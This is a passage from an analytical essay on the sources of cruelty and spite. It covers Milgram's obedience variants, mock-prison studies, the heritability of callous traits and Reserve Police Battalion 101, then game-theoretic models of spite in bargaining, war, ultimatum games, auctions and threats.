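Milgram went on to run 23 versions of the experiment. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled the 21 in which obeying meant going all the way to 450 volts, and found that 43.6% of 740 people did so. The average hides very large differences:

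| Version | Reached 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch | 37 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, crying out | 25 of 40 |
| The same, with women as teachers | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Teacher held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter left, giving a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
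| Teacher chose the shock level himself | 1 of 40 |

The last row is the best evidence that these people had no general wish to hurt the learner. When nobody told them to increase the shocks, almost none of the 40 went to the maximum, though with so few people the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 13%. In another version, the learner urged the teacher to continue and the experimenter told him to stop, and all 20 teachers stopped.

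The situation made a big difference, but so did the person. In the version of Milgram's obedience experiment where the learner cried out from the next room, 15 of the 40 participants refused to finish giving the shocks, under the same orders that the other 25 obeyed.

### Obedience or belief in a cause

Milgram thought that people who take orders can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else and stop feeling responsible. *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty* (Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel, 2019) argues instead that people willingly harm others for a leader when they identify with him and believe the harm serves a worthy cause, which in Milgram's laboratory was science.

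The experimenter's four replies seem to support this. The first three were closer to requests and often worked, while the fourth was the only direct order and always led to refusal. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, answer that a polite request from an authority can feel like a command. The fourth reply also broke the experimenter's promise that people could leave.

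Grzyb and Dolinski have other objections to the idea of willing followers. The teachers' distress doesn't suggest commitment to a cause, and people obeyed just as much in a recent experiment whose supposed purpose was a commercial marketing test. They also discuss a simpler explanation, that people fear confronting the experimenter face to face. In versions where people could stop without a confrontation, about 11% went to the end, compared with about 55% in the others.

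Grzyb and Dolinski ran a milder version of Milgram's experiment in Poland that ended at 150 volts, a third of his maximum. Of the 40 people who only tested the learner, 36 pressed every switch, compared with 31 of the 40 who had first taught him the material. That difference could be due to chance. The results suggest that high obedience isn't confined to America in the 1960s, at least up to 150 volts.

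### Two mock prisons

In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his team paid students $15 a day to live in a mock prison at Stanford University. From 75 applicants, they chose the 24 who seemed most stable and randomly assigned them to be prisoners or guards. Some guards became so cruel that Zimbardo ended the planned two-week study after six days. His team concluded that the cruelty was a natural result of wearing a guard's uniform and having a guard's power.

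However, the experimenters gave the Stanford guards guidance as well as uniforms. In his briefing, quoted in Reicher and Haslam's *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny* (2006), Zimbardo told the guards that they could make the prisoners feel bored, afraid and powerless. For *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019), Thibault Le Texier searched the Stanford archives and found that the experimenters had supplied rules and a daily schedule, partly taken from an earlier student exercise, and had let the guards believe that only the prisoners were being studied. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel drew on a recording of the study's "warden" meeting one of the guards, and concluded that the experimenters had directly encouraged guards to act tough. Even so, only some guards were brutal. Others were strict but fair, and a few sided with the prisoners.

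Instructions seem to affect how cruelly guards behave. In 1979 Lovibond, Mithiran and Adams ran mock prisons in which they told guards to be authoritarian, democratic or participatory. Only the authoritarian instructions produced behaviour like that in the Stanford prison experiment. This is evidence against the claim that a role alone makes people cruel, but not against situationism in general, because a person in charge who asks for toughness is part of the situation.

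Reicher and Haslam's own study, which the BBC filmed and broadcast, put 15 men in a purpose-built prison for eight days. The five guards had keys, better food, an isolation cell and the power to put prisoners on bread and water. The experimenters banned violence but otherwise gave them no guidance on how to keep order. Several guards were uneasy about using their power, and the guards never agreed on how to behave. The prisoners at first competed for a promised promotion to guard. Once no more promotions were possible, they united and the guards' regime collapsed. Everyone then formed a commune, but it could not deal with members who broke its rules, and by the end many were ready to tolerate a harsher regime than the first.

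Reicher and Haslam conclude that people accept tyranny when their groups fail and leave them powerless, but a single group of 15 men can't establish this. Zimbardo (2006), in *On rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, attacked the scientific legitimacy of research made for television. Reicher and Haslam had also selected, from 332 applicants, well-adjusted men with low scores on authoritarianism and aggressiveness. Their study shows that power does not make every group of guards cruel, but less carefully chosen guards might have acted differently.

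### Who volunteers for a prison

The Stanford team screened its applicants too, but people who apply to live in a prison may differ from others in ways that screening misses. Carnahan and McFarland (2007), in *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, tested this by placing two advertisements in American university newspapers. One copied the Stanford advertisement for "a psychological study of prison life", with the pay raised to $70 a day, and the other left out the words "of prison life".

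Carnahan and McFarland excluded applicants with a history of mental illness, crime or repeated fighting, which left 30 volunteers for the prison study and 61 for the ordinary study. The prison volunteers were more aggressive, authoritarian, Machiavellian, narcissistic and keen on social hierarchy, and less empathetic and altruistic. The largest gap, in aggressiveness, was about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale., Carnahan and McFarland could use these scores to identify which advertisement a man had answered with 80% accuracy, a modest improvement on the 67% they would have achieved by guessing "the ordinary study" for everyone.

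Nobody in this study entered a prison, so it can't show whether such men would be crueller as guards. It also can't explain why the Stanford guards behaved differently from the prisoners, because the roles were assigned at random. Self-selection might explain why the guards as a group became cruel, if men who were slightly more aggressive than average encouraged each other. One hint that the Stanford men were unusual is their average score of 4.57 on a test of authoritarianism, compared with 3.78 for the people psychologists used to develop the test and 4.73 for a sample of inmates at San Quentin prison.

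Carnahan and McFarland also cite a follow-up to Milgram's experiments in which 40 men who had given every shock scored higher on the same test of authoritarianism than 40 who had refused. But people who readily submit to authority don't necessarily enjoy cruelty.

### What twin studies show

If traits matter, it is worth asking where they come from. Researchers estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of those that vary between people. The simplest estimate of heritability is

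*h*² = 2(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

where *r*₁ is the correlation between identical twins on some trait and *r*₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. If these are 0.6 and 0.35, heritability is 50%. Influences that make twins in the same family alike account for another 10%, and the remaining 40% comes from experiences the twins don't share and from errors in measurement.

In a 2005 study of about 3,700 pairs of seven-year-old twins in England and Wales, Essi Viding and colleagues estimated the heritability of extreme callousness at 67%. Antisocial behaviour was 81% heritable among children who were also callous and 30% heritable among those who were not. In 2008 Philip Vernon and colleagues estimated heritability at 64% for psychopathy, 59% for narcissism and 31% for Machiavellianism in a much smaller study of adult twins. These traits are closer to indifference than to sadism or spite, so the figures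 don't measure how heritable a desire for others' suffering is.

A heritability of 60% for callousness means that genetic differences account for 60% of the variation in callousness among the people studied, in the conditions they live in. It doesn't mean that 60% of any one person's callousness comes from his genes. Suppose a new order makes everyone in a population give shocks 200 volts stronger than before. The twin correlations stay the same, so heritability does too, even though the order has caused great harm. A highly heritable trait may also still be changeable, because a treatment nobody has tried yet contributes nothing to the variation.

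The estimates also exaggerate the role of genes if parents and teachers treat identical twins more alike than fraternal ones. The formula counts some effects of experience as genetic, too. If a heritable love of risk leads two identical twins to join a gang, and life in the gang makes them cruel, their similarity raises the estimated heritability of cruelty.

Traits such as psychopathy persist to some extent. Donald Lynam and colleagues reported in 2007 that psychopathy scores at age 13 correlated at about 0.3 with scores at 24. That is notable over 11 years, but the early scores explain only about a tenth of the variation in the later ones. Violence is also concentrated in a few people. In a 2014 study of about 2.4 million people in Sweden, Örjan Falk and colleagues found that 1% accounted for 63% of convictions for violent crime.

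That is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone is equally likely to be cruel, though the 1% may also have had unusually bad circumstances. Convictions cover only violence that the state punishes, so these figures rarely include soldiers or police who kill civilians on the state's orders.

### Scarcity, peers and harsh societies

Circumstances can also change how people behave when nobody gives them orders. In the experiment where Namibian herders could destroy each other's income, Prediger and colleagues found that herders from an area with much poorer grazing were considerably more likely to do so than herders from a neighbouring area. This fits the earlier point that rivals who divide a fixed stock can gain from each other's losses. But the herders were not randomly assigned to the two areas, so the communities may have differed in other ways.

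Michal Bauer and colleagues, in *Social contagion of ethnic hostility* (2018), ran a more controlled test with adolescents in eastern Slovakia, where there is much hostility towards the Roma minority. Each could pay to destroy another person's money after seeing what peers had chosen. Destructive peers had more than twice as much influence when the victim was Roma as when the victim belonged to the majority. After seeing peaceful peers, the adolescents treated both groups alike. Some of them apparently had a hostility that they showed only after others had acted on it.

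Ingo Zettler and colleagues (2025) compared measures of corruption, inequality, poverty and violence in 183 countries with questionnaires from about 1.8 million people, most of them completed years after the conditions were measured. People in countries with worse conditions scored somewhat higher on D, the common core of the dark traits, and American states showed a similar pattern. Harsh conditions may teach people that they gain by exploiting others. Bad conditions tend to last, however, so measuring them first doesn't rule out that selfish people helped to create them. The kind of person who fills in an online personality test may also differ between countries.

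These findings are compatible with high heritability, because genes could explain most of the differences between people within each of two countries even if poverty and violence caused the entire gap between the countries.

### The police battalion

Historians have argued over the same question in the case of Reserve Police Battalion 101. In July 1942 its men, mostly middle-aged reservists from Hamburg, received orders to kill the Jews of Józefów in Poland. Their commander, Wilhelm Trapp, offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of some 500 stepped forward at once. The others carried out the order, and by the end of the day the battalion had shot about 1,500 people.

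Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) attributes the shooting of Jews by Reserve Police Battalion 101 mainly to conformity, deference to authority and the brutalising effect of killing itself. Browning estimated that between 10% and 20% of the men refused or found ways to avoid shooting. A smaller core became eager killers, and most followed orders but did not volunteer for more. He drew on Milgram's obedience experiments and the Stanford prison experiment. Daniel Goldhagen, in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), used much of the same testimony to argue that the men killed because they shared a German antisemitism that made killing Jews seem right.

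Because of Trapp's offer, neither historian can explain the killing by fear of punishment. Goldhagen stresses that men humiliated their victims when nobody had ordered it, and posed for photographs. Pressure to conform doesn't explain this well. Browning replies that non-Germans also killed Jews in large numbers. He also points to a few men from Luxembourg in the battalion, who grew up outside German culture but seem to have behaved much like the rest, though the evidence about them is thin.

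Much of the dispute is about how far to believe the killers. Most of the testimony comes from interrogations in the 1960s, when the men had good reason to deny hating their victims. Goldhagen largely discounted such denials unless other evidence supported them. This kept him from being misled by lies, but it also excluded much of the evidence that could have counted against his theory.

Goldhagen thinks an entire culture had taught ordinary people to see murder as justified, which resembles the theory of willing followers more than a theory of sadism. Neither his account nor Browning's explains by itself why men from the same city, under the same orders, divided into refusers, followers and enthusiasts. Browning's three groups describe the battalion better than a single motive does, whatever he or Goldhagen believed about the majority.

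### How people and situations combine

People choose many of their situations. *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants* (McFarland and Carnahan, 2009) adds that those in charge also choose whom to let in. At Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees in 2003, the guards' commander testified that two ringleaders had asked to work in the section where the abuse happened. According to The Psychologist, Carnahan and McFarland suggested that similar people there may have weakened one another's restraint. But self-selection isn't always necessary for cruelty. Carnahan and McFarland also cite a study of Brazilian police torturers that found no sign of earlier sadism.

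Someone also has to design the situation. Researchers set up the Stanford prison, and superiors ordered the men of Battalion 101 to kill the Jews of Józefów. But followers can add cruelty of their own. *Shock Treatment* cites research showing that Nazi officials, including Adolf Eichmann, who organised deportations to the death camps, often believed in what they were doing and showed initiative beyond their orders. Going beyond orders is better evidence of a person's own motives than obeying them, though it may reflect ambition or ideology as easily as sadism.

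If the situation matters most, the best remedies are to limit what anyone can order, make refusal safe and bring people face to face with those they harm. Milgram's results suggest that seeing others refuse is especially effective, since only 4 of 40 people continued to the maximum shock after two others had refused. If followers believe in the cause, making refusal safe won't help much because they don't want to refuse, so someone has to challenge the cause. If disposition matters most, it makes sense to keep callous or sadistic people away from the powerless and to treat such traits early in life.

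Screening out cruel people does much more good for positions of command than for positions that carry out orders. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 25 would give the maximum shock unprompted and 625, including those 25, would give it if ordered, which are the proportions in two versions of Milgram's experiment. Excluding the 25 still leaves 600 who would obey a cruel order. But if only the 25 would ever give such an order, keeping them out of command would protect the victims from all 625. Screening would not help if the order came from someone who took no pleasure in cruelty but thought the victims deserved it.

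## How spite shrinks the set of acceptable agreements

A negotiator with no authority over the other side can still harm them by refusing to agree, and a spiteful negotiator has more reason to refuse than a self-interested one. How often this prevents a deal depends on how spiteful both sides are and what they know about each other.

### The range of acceptable splits

Suppose two parties can divide 100 between them, and neither gets anything if they disagree. The first has a spite weight of *a* and the second has a spite weight of *b*. If the first gets *x*, their utilities are

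*U*₁ = *x* − *a*(100 − *x*)

*U*₂ = (100 − *x*) − *b* · *x*

Disagreement is worth zero to both parties. The first party therefore accepts a split if *x* is at least 100 · *a*/(1 + *a*), and the second accepts it if *x* is at most 100/(1 + *b*). In any agreement, *x* has to lie between these limits.

| *a* | *b* | What the first party can get in a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 33.3 to 100 |
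| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33.3 to 66.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 to 66.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 50 only |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | No deal: the first party needs at least 60, and the second allows at most 40 |

When both weights are 1, an even split gives each party 50 − 50 = 0, so neither prefers it to disagreement. Doubling the amount at stake wouldn't help, since each would then get 100 − 100 = 0. With milder spite, at weights of 0.5, an even split is worth 25 to each party, half its value if they were self-interested.

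Most negotiators keep something if the talks fail, and the same limits then apply to whatever the two sides would gain by agreeing. In an example from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), two states can divide $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with equal chances of winning. War is worth $30 to each, so peace saves $40 in total, and self-interested states will both accept any split that gives each more than $30. If both have a spite weight of 0.5, each insists on at least a third of the $40 as well as its $30, so the range shrinks from $30–$70 to about $43–$57. At a weight of 1, only an even split is left, which matches Konrad and Morath's result for a world of two states.

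### When both sides prefer to lose

The width of the range is

100 · (1 − *ab*) / ((1 + *a*)(1 + *b*))

If the parties weight each other's losses by *a* and *b*, the range of divisions they both prefer to disagreement shrinks to zero when *a* times *b* is 1. Above that, no division of a gain makes both better off than disagreement, but some shared losses do. For example, if both weights are 1.5 and each party loses 10, each values the outcome at −10 + 1.5 × 10 = +5.

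The threshold is the same for unequal losses. Suppose the first party loses *L*₁ and the second loses *L*₂. The first is pleased if *L*₁ is less than *a* · *L*₂, and the second is pleased if *L*₂ is less than *b* · *L*₁. Both conditions can hold only if *ab* is above 1.

Both parties can prefer a disaster even if one of them is only moderately spiteful. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 0.5, a disaster that costs the first party 30 and the second 10 is worth +10 to the first and +5 to the second. But if the second party is purely self-interested, some deal is always acceptable to both, however spiteful the first is. With *a* at 4 and *b* at zero, both accept any deal that gives the first party between 80 and 100.

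Fearon argues that war is always wasteful for the states that fight it, because both would have done better to agree on the same outcome without fighting. He makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Two sufficiently spiteful states are a similar exception, even if neither enjoys fighting. If both sides in his example had spite weights of 1.5, war would be worth 30 − 45 = −15 to each, and an even split would be worth 50 − 75 = −25. Both would choose war, and no other split would be better than war for both.

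### How spite can win a larger share

The bargaining range doesn't determine which deal the parties will choose. A standard prediction is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over disagreement. With the utilities used here, this is the midpoint of the range.

Two self-interested parties would therefore split 100 evenly. If the first has a spite weight of 0.5 and the second is self-interested, both would accept any split that gives the first between 33.3 and 100, and the midpoint gives him two thirds. He gets more because he loses less if they fail to agree. This requires the other party to know he is spiteful, as with the firm in the market example.

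The advantage also depends on how they bargain. If the self-interested party makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the spiteful one gets about 33, whereas a self-interested responder would get almost nothing. If the spiteful party makes the offer, his spite gains him nothing, since a self-interested proposer could also demand nearly everything.

Two parties with weights of 0.5 split the money evenly, as they would without spite, so neither gains any money from it. Each could still gain by becoming more spiteful than the other. People can't easily change what they feel, but a government can send a negotiator who is known to hate the other side. If the second party's weight stays at 0.5, a negotiator with a weight of 1.9 would raise the first party's share to about 66. A negotiator with a weight of 2.1 would get nothing, because *ab* would be above 1. The most profitable degree of spite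 is just below the level that makes agreement impossible, so a small misjudgement could prevent a deal.

### When nobody knows who is spiteful

Two sides may miss a deal that would suit them both if one can't tell how spiteful the other is. Suppose one responder in five has a spite weight of 1 and the rest are self-interested. A self-interested proposer who can't tell them apart could offer an even split and keep 50 of the 100. Everyone would accept, though the spiteful responders might need a penny more. If he offers almost nothing, only the self-interested four fifths accept, but he expects to get about 80 on average. He therefore makes the low offer, and a fifth of the bargains fail.

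In general, a proposer must offer a share of *s*/(1 + *s*) to satisfy responders with a spite weight of *s*. He does so only if such responders make up a fraction of the population larger than *s*/(1 + *s*). When they are a fifth of the population, he will satisfy them if their weight is below 0.25 and risk rejection if it is higher. In this example, mild spite slightly improves offers and causes no failures, but deals fail when spite is strong and too rare for the proposer to accommodate.

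A spiteful responder could try to warn the proposer, but a self-interested responder would give the same warning to get a better offer. Fearon uses this problem to explain how rational leaders can end up at war. In his model, one state decides how much disputed territory to seize, and the other either gives way or fights. The first state doesn't know how much the second would mind a war. A larger grab gains more if the second gives way but is more likely to start a war. The first state's best choice usually carries some risk of war, unless war would be very damaging to it. If the second state can announce beforehand what it would fight for, and loses nothing by announcing this, the risk stays the same.

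He illustrates this with the crisis before the First World War. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Such statements had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia had reason to sound tougher than it was. On 18 July the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

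Hidden spite is one reason a state might be more willing to fight than its rival expects. In the example of two states dividing $100, a self-interested opponent would let the first state take up to $70, while an opponent with a spite weight of 1 would fight over anything above $50. If there is a one-in-five chance that the opponent is spiteful, demanding $70 yields an average of 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = $62. This is more than the $50 the first state could get safely, so if it is self-interested, it accepts a 20% risk of war.

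Actions are more convincing than words, but only if a less determined state might not want to take them. Fearon mentions building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances, though actions such as mobilisation can themselves make war more likely. A responder can reveal his spite by turning down good offers. A self-interested person who refuses 30 out of 100 loses 30, whereas someone with a spite weight of 1 is glad to refuse. But each refusal destroys a deal, and a self-interested person might also refuse if he expects a tough reputation to earn him more later.

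### Why people refuse money

The ultimatum game is the simplest test of these predictions. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders refused 16% of offers. Under the spite-weight formula, a responder who refuses 40% of the money has a weight above 2/3, and one who refuses 20% has a weight above 1/4.

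Those limits hold only if spite is the reason for refusing. Responders might instead hope to teach the proposer to be more generous, though *Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* points out that this reasoning fails when the two are unlikely to meet again. *Ultimatum game* (2023) lists several other reasons responders might refuse, including envy and not wanting the experimenter to think they need the money.

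Inequity aversion is a more serious rival explanation to spite. If people refuse low offers only because they dislike unequal shares, they should also share their money in the dictator game, where the other player has no say. Brañas-Garza and colleagues found that only some do. *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game* (2018) objects that people also give money in the dictator game out of a general wish to do the right thing, so the test doesn't isolate a dislike of unequal shares. It also cites experiments in which responders refused more low offers under time pressure and fewer after a forced delay. This suggests that some refusals come from brief anger, and that a pause in negotiations might save some deals.

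Another way to separate the motives is to check whether people who refuse low offers also pay to punish in a different game. In *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, 263 of 453 participants refused at least one unfair offer. As a group, they were no more or less prosocial than the others. Of these, 144 also paid to punish in a third-party punishment game, where the punisher is not the one treated unfairly, and they were much more prosocial than average. The remaining 119 must then have been well below average. The researchers call these 119 spiteful punishers, although some may have cared about unfairness only when they were the victims.

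If we accept that label, about a quarter of all participants and just under half of those who refused were spiteful. Counting every refusal as spite could therefore make the estimate about twice as high as it should be.

The two motives may also work together. In the model of *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), a responder refuses some positive offers if and only if he is at least slightly spiteful. When spite is weak, responders hold out for higher offers the more they think about what would happen if everyone acted as they do. Fair-minded punishers have a little spite and do a lot of this moral reasoning, while spiteful punishers have a lot of spite and do a moderate amount of it. These results depend on how the model defines its motives, so they don't establish what responders actually feel.

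### Levine's estimates

Levine used refusals and demands together to estimate how spite varies between people. His data came from ultimatum games in four countries, where people played ten rounds for $10 or a similar amount. He used only the last round, so that players had had time to learn, and sorted the demands into three groups:

| Proposer demanded about | Number of demands | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
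| $5 | 37 | 100% |
| $6 | 67 | 82% |
| $7 or more | 26 | 65% |

Overall, responders refused 21 of the 130 demands, or 16%.

A fixed spite weight can't explain these figures. Levine assumed that the middle group of players, who demanded $6, sometimes accepted a $7 demand and sometimes refused it. They must then have been indifferent between getting $3 while the proposer got $7 and both getting nothing, which gives them a spite weight of 3/7. But a proposer with that weight should demand $7, because the expected utility is 0.65 × (7 − 3/7 × 3) = 3.71, compared with 0.8 × (6 − 3/7 × 4) = 3.43 for demanding $6 (Levine rounded the acceptance rate down to 80%).

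In Levine's revised model, a player's weight is an average of his own spite and his opponent's, with the opponent's counted 0.45 times as much. Levine chose values that put 20% of people at a spite weight of 0.9 and 52% at 0.22. The remaining 28% are altruists who value another's dollar at 29 cents.

If two people from this population recognised each other's type, they could always find a deal:

| Pair | What the first could get out of 100 |
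|---|---|
| Spiteful and spiteful | 47 to 53 |
| Spiteful and middle | 41 to 70 |
| Spiteful and altruistic | 35 to 93 |
| Middle and middle | 18 to 82 |

Two very spiteful people would both accept only a very narrow range of deals, but only 4% of random pairs would consist of two such people. On these estimates, deals fail mostly because proposers don't know how spiteful the other person is.

The 20% figure is uncertain. It is the share of proposers who demanded $7 or more, whom Levine assumed to be the spiteful ones. The data are also consistent with other values, with the weight of the most spiteful group anywhere between 0.73 and 1. He in effect calls his choice "somewhat arbitrary", and the same values could also have led all proposers to demand $7, or all to demand $8.

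Levine's estimates did better in another game, in which two players take turns either taking most of a growing sum or passing. In the last round, 18% of those who could take the money passed it to the other player. Levine used that round to estimate how generous the altruists are, then predicted the earlier rounds without adjusting anything else. Players fell short of the best choices under his model by about 1.5 cents per game, compared with 14.5 cents under a model that assumes everyone is selfish.

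They did worse in a four-player game by John Van Huyck and colleagues, in which people could be spiteful but very few were. The players moved only once, so they couldn't react to anyone else's behaviour. Levine took this as a sign that some of the apparent spite in bargaining is retaliation.

Spite also loses its power when many people compete to make the same deal. In a market experiment, nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them and nothing to the seller. By the seventh round the price had always reached $9.95 or $10, as it would with selfish buyers. A spiteful buyer who bids low can't prevent the sale, because another buyer will get the object instead.

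### Bidding to make a rival pay

In an auction, a spiteful person who expects to lose can still hurt the winner by raising the price. In *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003) modelled bidders whose utility, when they lose, falls by the winner's profit times a factor that works like a spite weight.

In a second-price auction with two bidders, each knows what the object is worth to him, and any value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A self-interested bidder should bid his true value. But if a bidder has a spite weight of 1, values the object at 40 and expects his rival to bid honestly, his best bid is 70, halfway between his own value and 100. If the rival values the object at 90, she pays 70 instead of 40. If she values it at 60, the spiteful bidder wins and pays 60 for something worth 40 to him.

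In the second case the object goes to the bidder who values it less, and the total value to the bidders and the seller drops from 60 to 40. This can't happen in the symmetric equilibrium that Morgan and colleagues study, where all bidders are equally spiteful. They all bid more, but the person who values the object most still wins, so spite moves money from the bidders to the seller without reducing the total value. With two bidders whose spite weights are 1, the seller's average revenue rises from 33 to 56 in a second-price auction. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays his own bid, it rises only to 44. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* argues that it is more realistic to assume that some bidders are more spiteful than others.

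Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham (2007), in *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, found that second-price auctions raise more revenue than first-price auctions unless the bidders are all purely self-interested or all completely malicious. Self-interested people in first-price auctions bid less than the object is worth to them, and spite moves bids closer to that value. Revealing everyone's valuations lowers revenue in second-price auctions and raises it in first-price ones.

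People bid too high in laboratory auctions, though not always out of spite. In one first-price experiment, bids were about two thirds of the bidder's value, compared with the half that standard theory predicts. A spite weight of 1 fits this result, but so does risk aversion, since a higher bid makes losing less likely. Morgan and colleagues proved that no pattern of bids in first-price auctions can distinguish spite from the usual model of risk aversion.

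Second-price auctions can separate spite from caution, because even a cautious person has no reason to bid above his true value in them. Subjects do overbid, but some may have misunderstood the rules, so Morgan and colleagues propose other tests. Spiteful people should bid less against a computer than against a person, and those who overbid in first-price auctions should also overbid in second-price ones. In an auction with a rising price, spiteful bidders should drop out at their true value while more than two bidders remain, because their exit doesn't yet set the price the winner pays.

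Later experiments give the spite explanation some support. *Spite vs. risk* used a second-price auction in which losers also have to pay. Spite and risk aversion predict different bids in this auction, and spite fitted the actual bids better. A separate measure of each person's spite was also consistent with how they bid, which is harder to explain as confusion.

*Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* models auctions in which bidders know how much each of them values the object. The model predicts that a bidder who values it less will overbid to hurt the likely winner, and that the likely winner will retaliate by bidding below his own value, so that the overbidder risks having to buy the object for more than it is worth to him. The experimental results were broadly consistent with the model. As in the ultimatum game, people seem to act on their own ill will and also respond to ill will in others.

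### Whether spite grows with the stakes

The formula treats a spite weight as a fixed number. It therefore predicts that when people can harm others at no loss to themselves, spiteful people will do as much harm as possible and everyone else will do none. People in Kimbrough and Reiss's bidding game came close to this. But in the public goods games that Levine examined, most of those who contributed gave only part of their money, whereas the formula predicts that they would give all or none of it.

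The formula also can't easily explain why anyone would refuse a very generous offer. Someone offered 60 out of 100 would need a spite weight above 1.5 to refuse. Yet *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* cites experiments with non-students in which some people refused offers of more than half. Either a few people are far more spiteful than Levine allows, or they refuse for another reason, such as not wanting to feel indebted.

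The weight can also change during a negotiation. Under Levine's estimates, a person from the middle group needs at least 18 out of 100 from someone like himself but about 30 from someone he thinks is spiteful. A greedy opening offer that makes him think the other person is spiteful can therefore lead him to reject deals he would have accepted before.

A bigger problem is that the formula ignores the size of the stakes. It implies that anyone spiteful enough to refuse $3 out of $10 would also refuse $3 million out of $10 million, which few people would do. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders refused less often when more money was at stake, even though proposers then offered a smaller share.

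One explanation is that people get only so much satisfaction from another's loss. Suppose a responder has a spite weight of 0.5, but his satisfaction from the proposer's loss is never worth more than $20 to him. He still refuses $3 out of $10, because 3 − 3.5 is negative, but he accepts $30 out of $100, because 30 − 20 is positive. If spite works like this, it will ruin many small deals but few large ones.

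But people can also value further gains less as they get richer. Suppose two rulers are so rich that another dollar is worth only a tenth as much to them as before, while they enjoy each other's losses as much as ever. A spite weight of 0.2 would then act like a weight of 2. The product of their weights would be 4, so they would prefer some mutual losses to any division of new wealth. If their enjoyment of each other's losses had faded just as quickly, their weights would still be 0.2, and they could agree on any split that gave each at least 17% of the new wealth. We can't learn from experiments with students and small sums which of these pleasures fades faster.

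## When harm becomes a threat or something to buy

Suppose a man threatens to burn down his neighbour's shed unless the neighbour pays him. The fire would leave the man worse off by 3, counting the effort and the risk, and the neighbour worse off by 10. If the man cares only about money, the neighbour can safely refuse, because the man would then lose 3 by burning the shed and gain nothing. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) finds that a threatener gets no money if carrying out the threat would leave him worse off and he cannot bind himself to it in advance.

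A taste for harm can make the threat credible. If the man values the neighbour's loss of 10 at half its size, burning the shed is worth −3 + 5 = 2 to him. He would do it after a refusal, so he needs no commitment device as long as the neighbour knows about his spite. As with burning money, his spite weight (0.5 here) only has to exceed his cost divided by the victim's loss, which is 0.3. If he could do 300 of damage for the same 3, a weight just above 0.01 would be enough.

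### The price of restraint

How much the neighbour must pay depends on what the man enjoys. In the table, a spiteful man values any loss to the neighbour, while a sadist values only the suffering the fire would cause.

| The man | Gain from burning the shed | Smallest payment he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Spiteful, values the loss at half its size | 2 | 1.33 |
| Sadist, values the suffering at half the loss | 2 | 2 |
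| Spiteful, values the loss at 1.5 times its size | 12 | 4.80 |
| Sadist, values the suffering at 1.5 times the loss | 12 | 12 |

The spiteful man accepts a smaller payment because he also values the neighbour's loss of the money. In the first row, each unit he receives is worth 1 to him as money and another 0.5 as the neighbour's loss, so 1.33 makes up for the 2 he gives up. If an insurer paid instead, he would need the full 2.

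The neighbour will pay up to 10 to save the shed, which isn't enough to buy off the sadist in the last row. But the neighbour can always afford to buy off a spiteful man, however strong the spite, because paying 10 would hurt the neighbour as much as the fire would and also make the spiteful man richer.

If they settle at the midpoint of the bargaining range, the neighbour pays 5.67 in the first case and 6 in the second. Either payment leaves him better off than a fire would, but worse off than if he had never met the man.

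All of this assumes that the man keeps his word. If he enjoys harm, the neighbour can believe his threat but has little reason to believe his promise to hold back, since he would still gain 2 by burning the shed after taking the money. Shavell and Spier's model also covers this case, for a harm that the threatener can inflict only once. If the two deal with each other for a known number of years, the man has no future payments to lose in the last year, so he would burn the shed then whether or not he was paid. The neighbour therefore won't pay that year, which removes the man's reason to wait the year before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the man burns the shed at the start and gets no money.

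Payments with no fixed end can restrain him. Suppose both men treat money next year as worth 90% of money now. Future payments of *p* a year are then worth 9*p* to the sadist who gains 2 from the fire, so he waits if *p* is at least 0.22. Paying for ever, starting now, costs the neighbour 10*p*, so he will pay up to 1 a year. A court that enforced the man's promise would let the neighbour settle with one payment, but it would also make threats more profitable.

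### Anger, real and pretended

People who don't usually enjoy harming others may enjoy it when they are angry. The economist Robert Frank argued in a 1988 book that emotions work as commitment devices. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that anger prompts people to punish someone who cheated them even when a calm calculation would tell them not to bother. In *Emotions*, Collins gives the example of a customer who threatens to complain about bad service. He ends up with 1 if he lets the matter drop and −1 if he complains, so the company ignores his threat. If complaining also gives him satisfaction worth 3, he ends up with 2 by complaining, and the company, knowing this, serves him well.

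Anger may also depend on what people expected. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) presents a model and an experiment in which anger makes spoken or written threats credible. In the model, whether someone carries out a threat depends on their beliefs as well as their payoffs. For example, someone who was sure their threat would work may be angrier when it fails.

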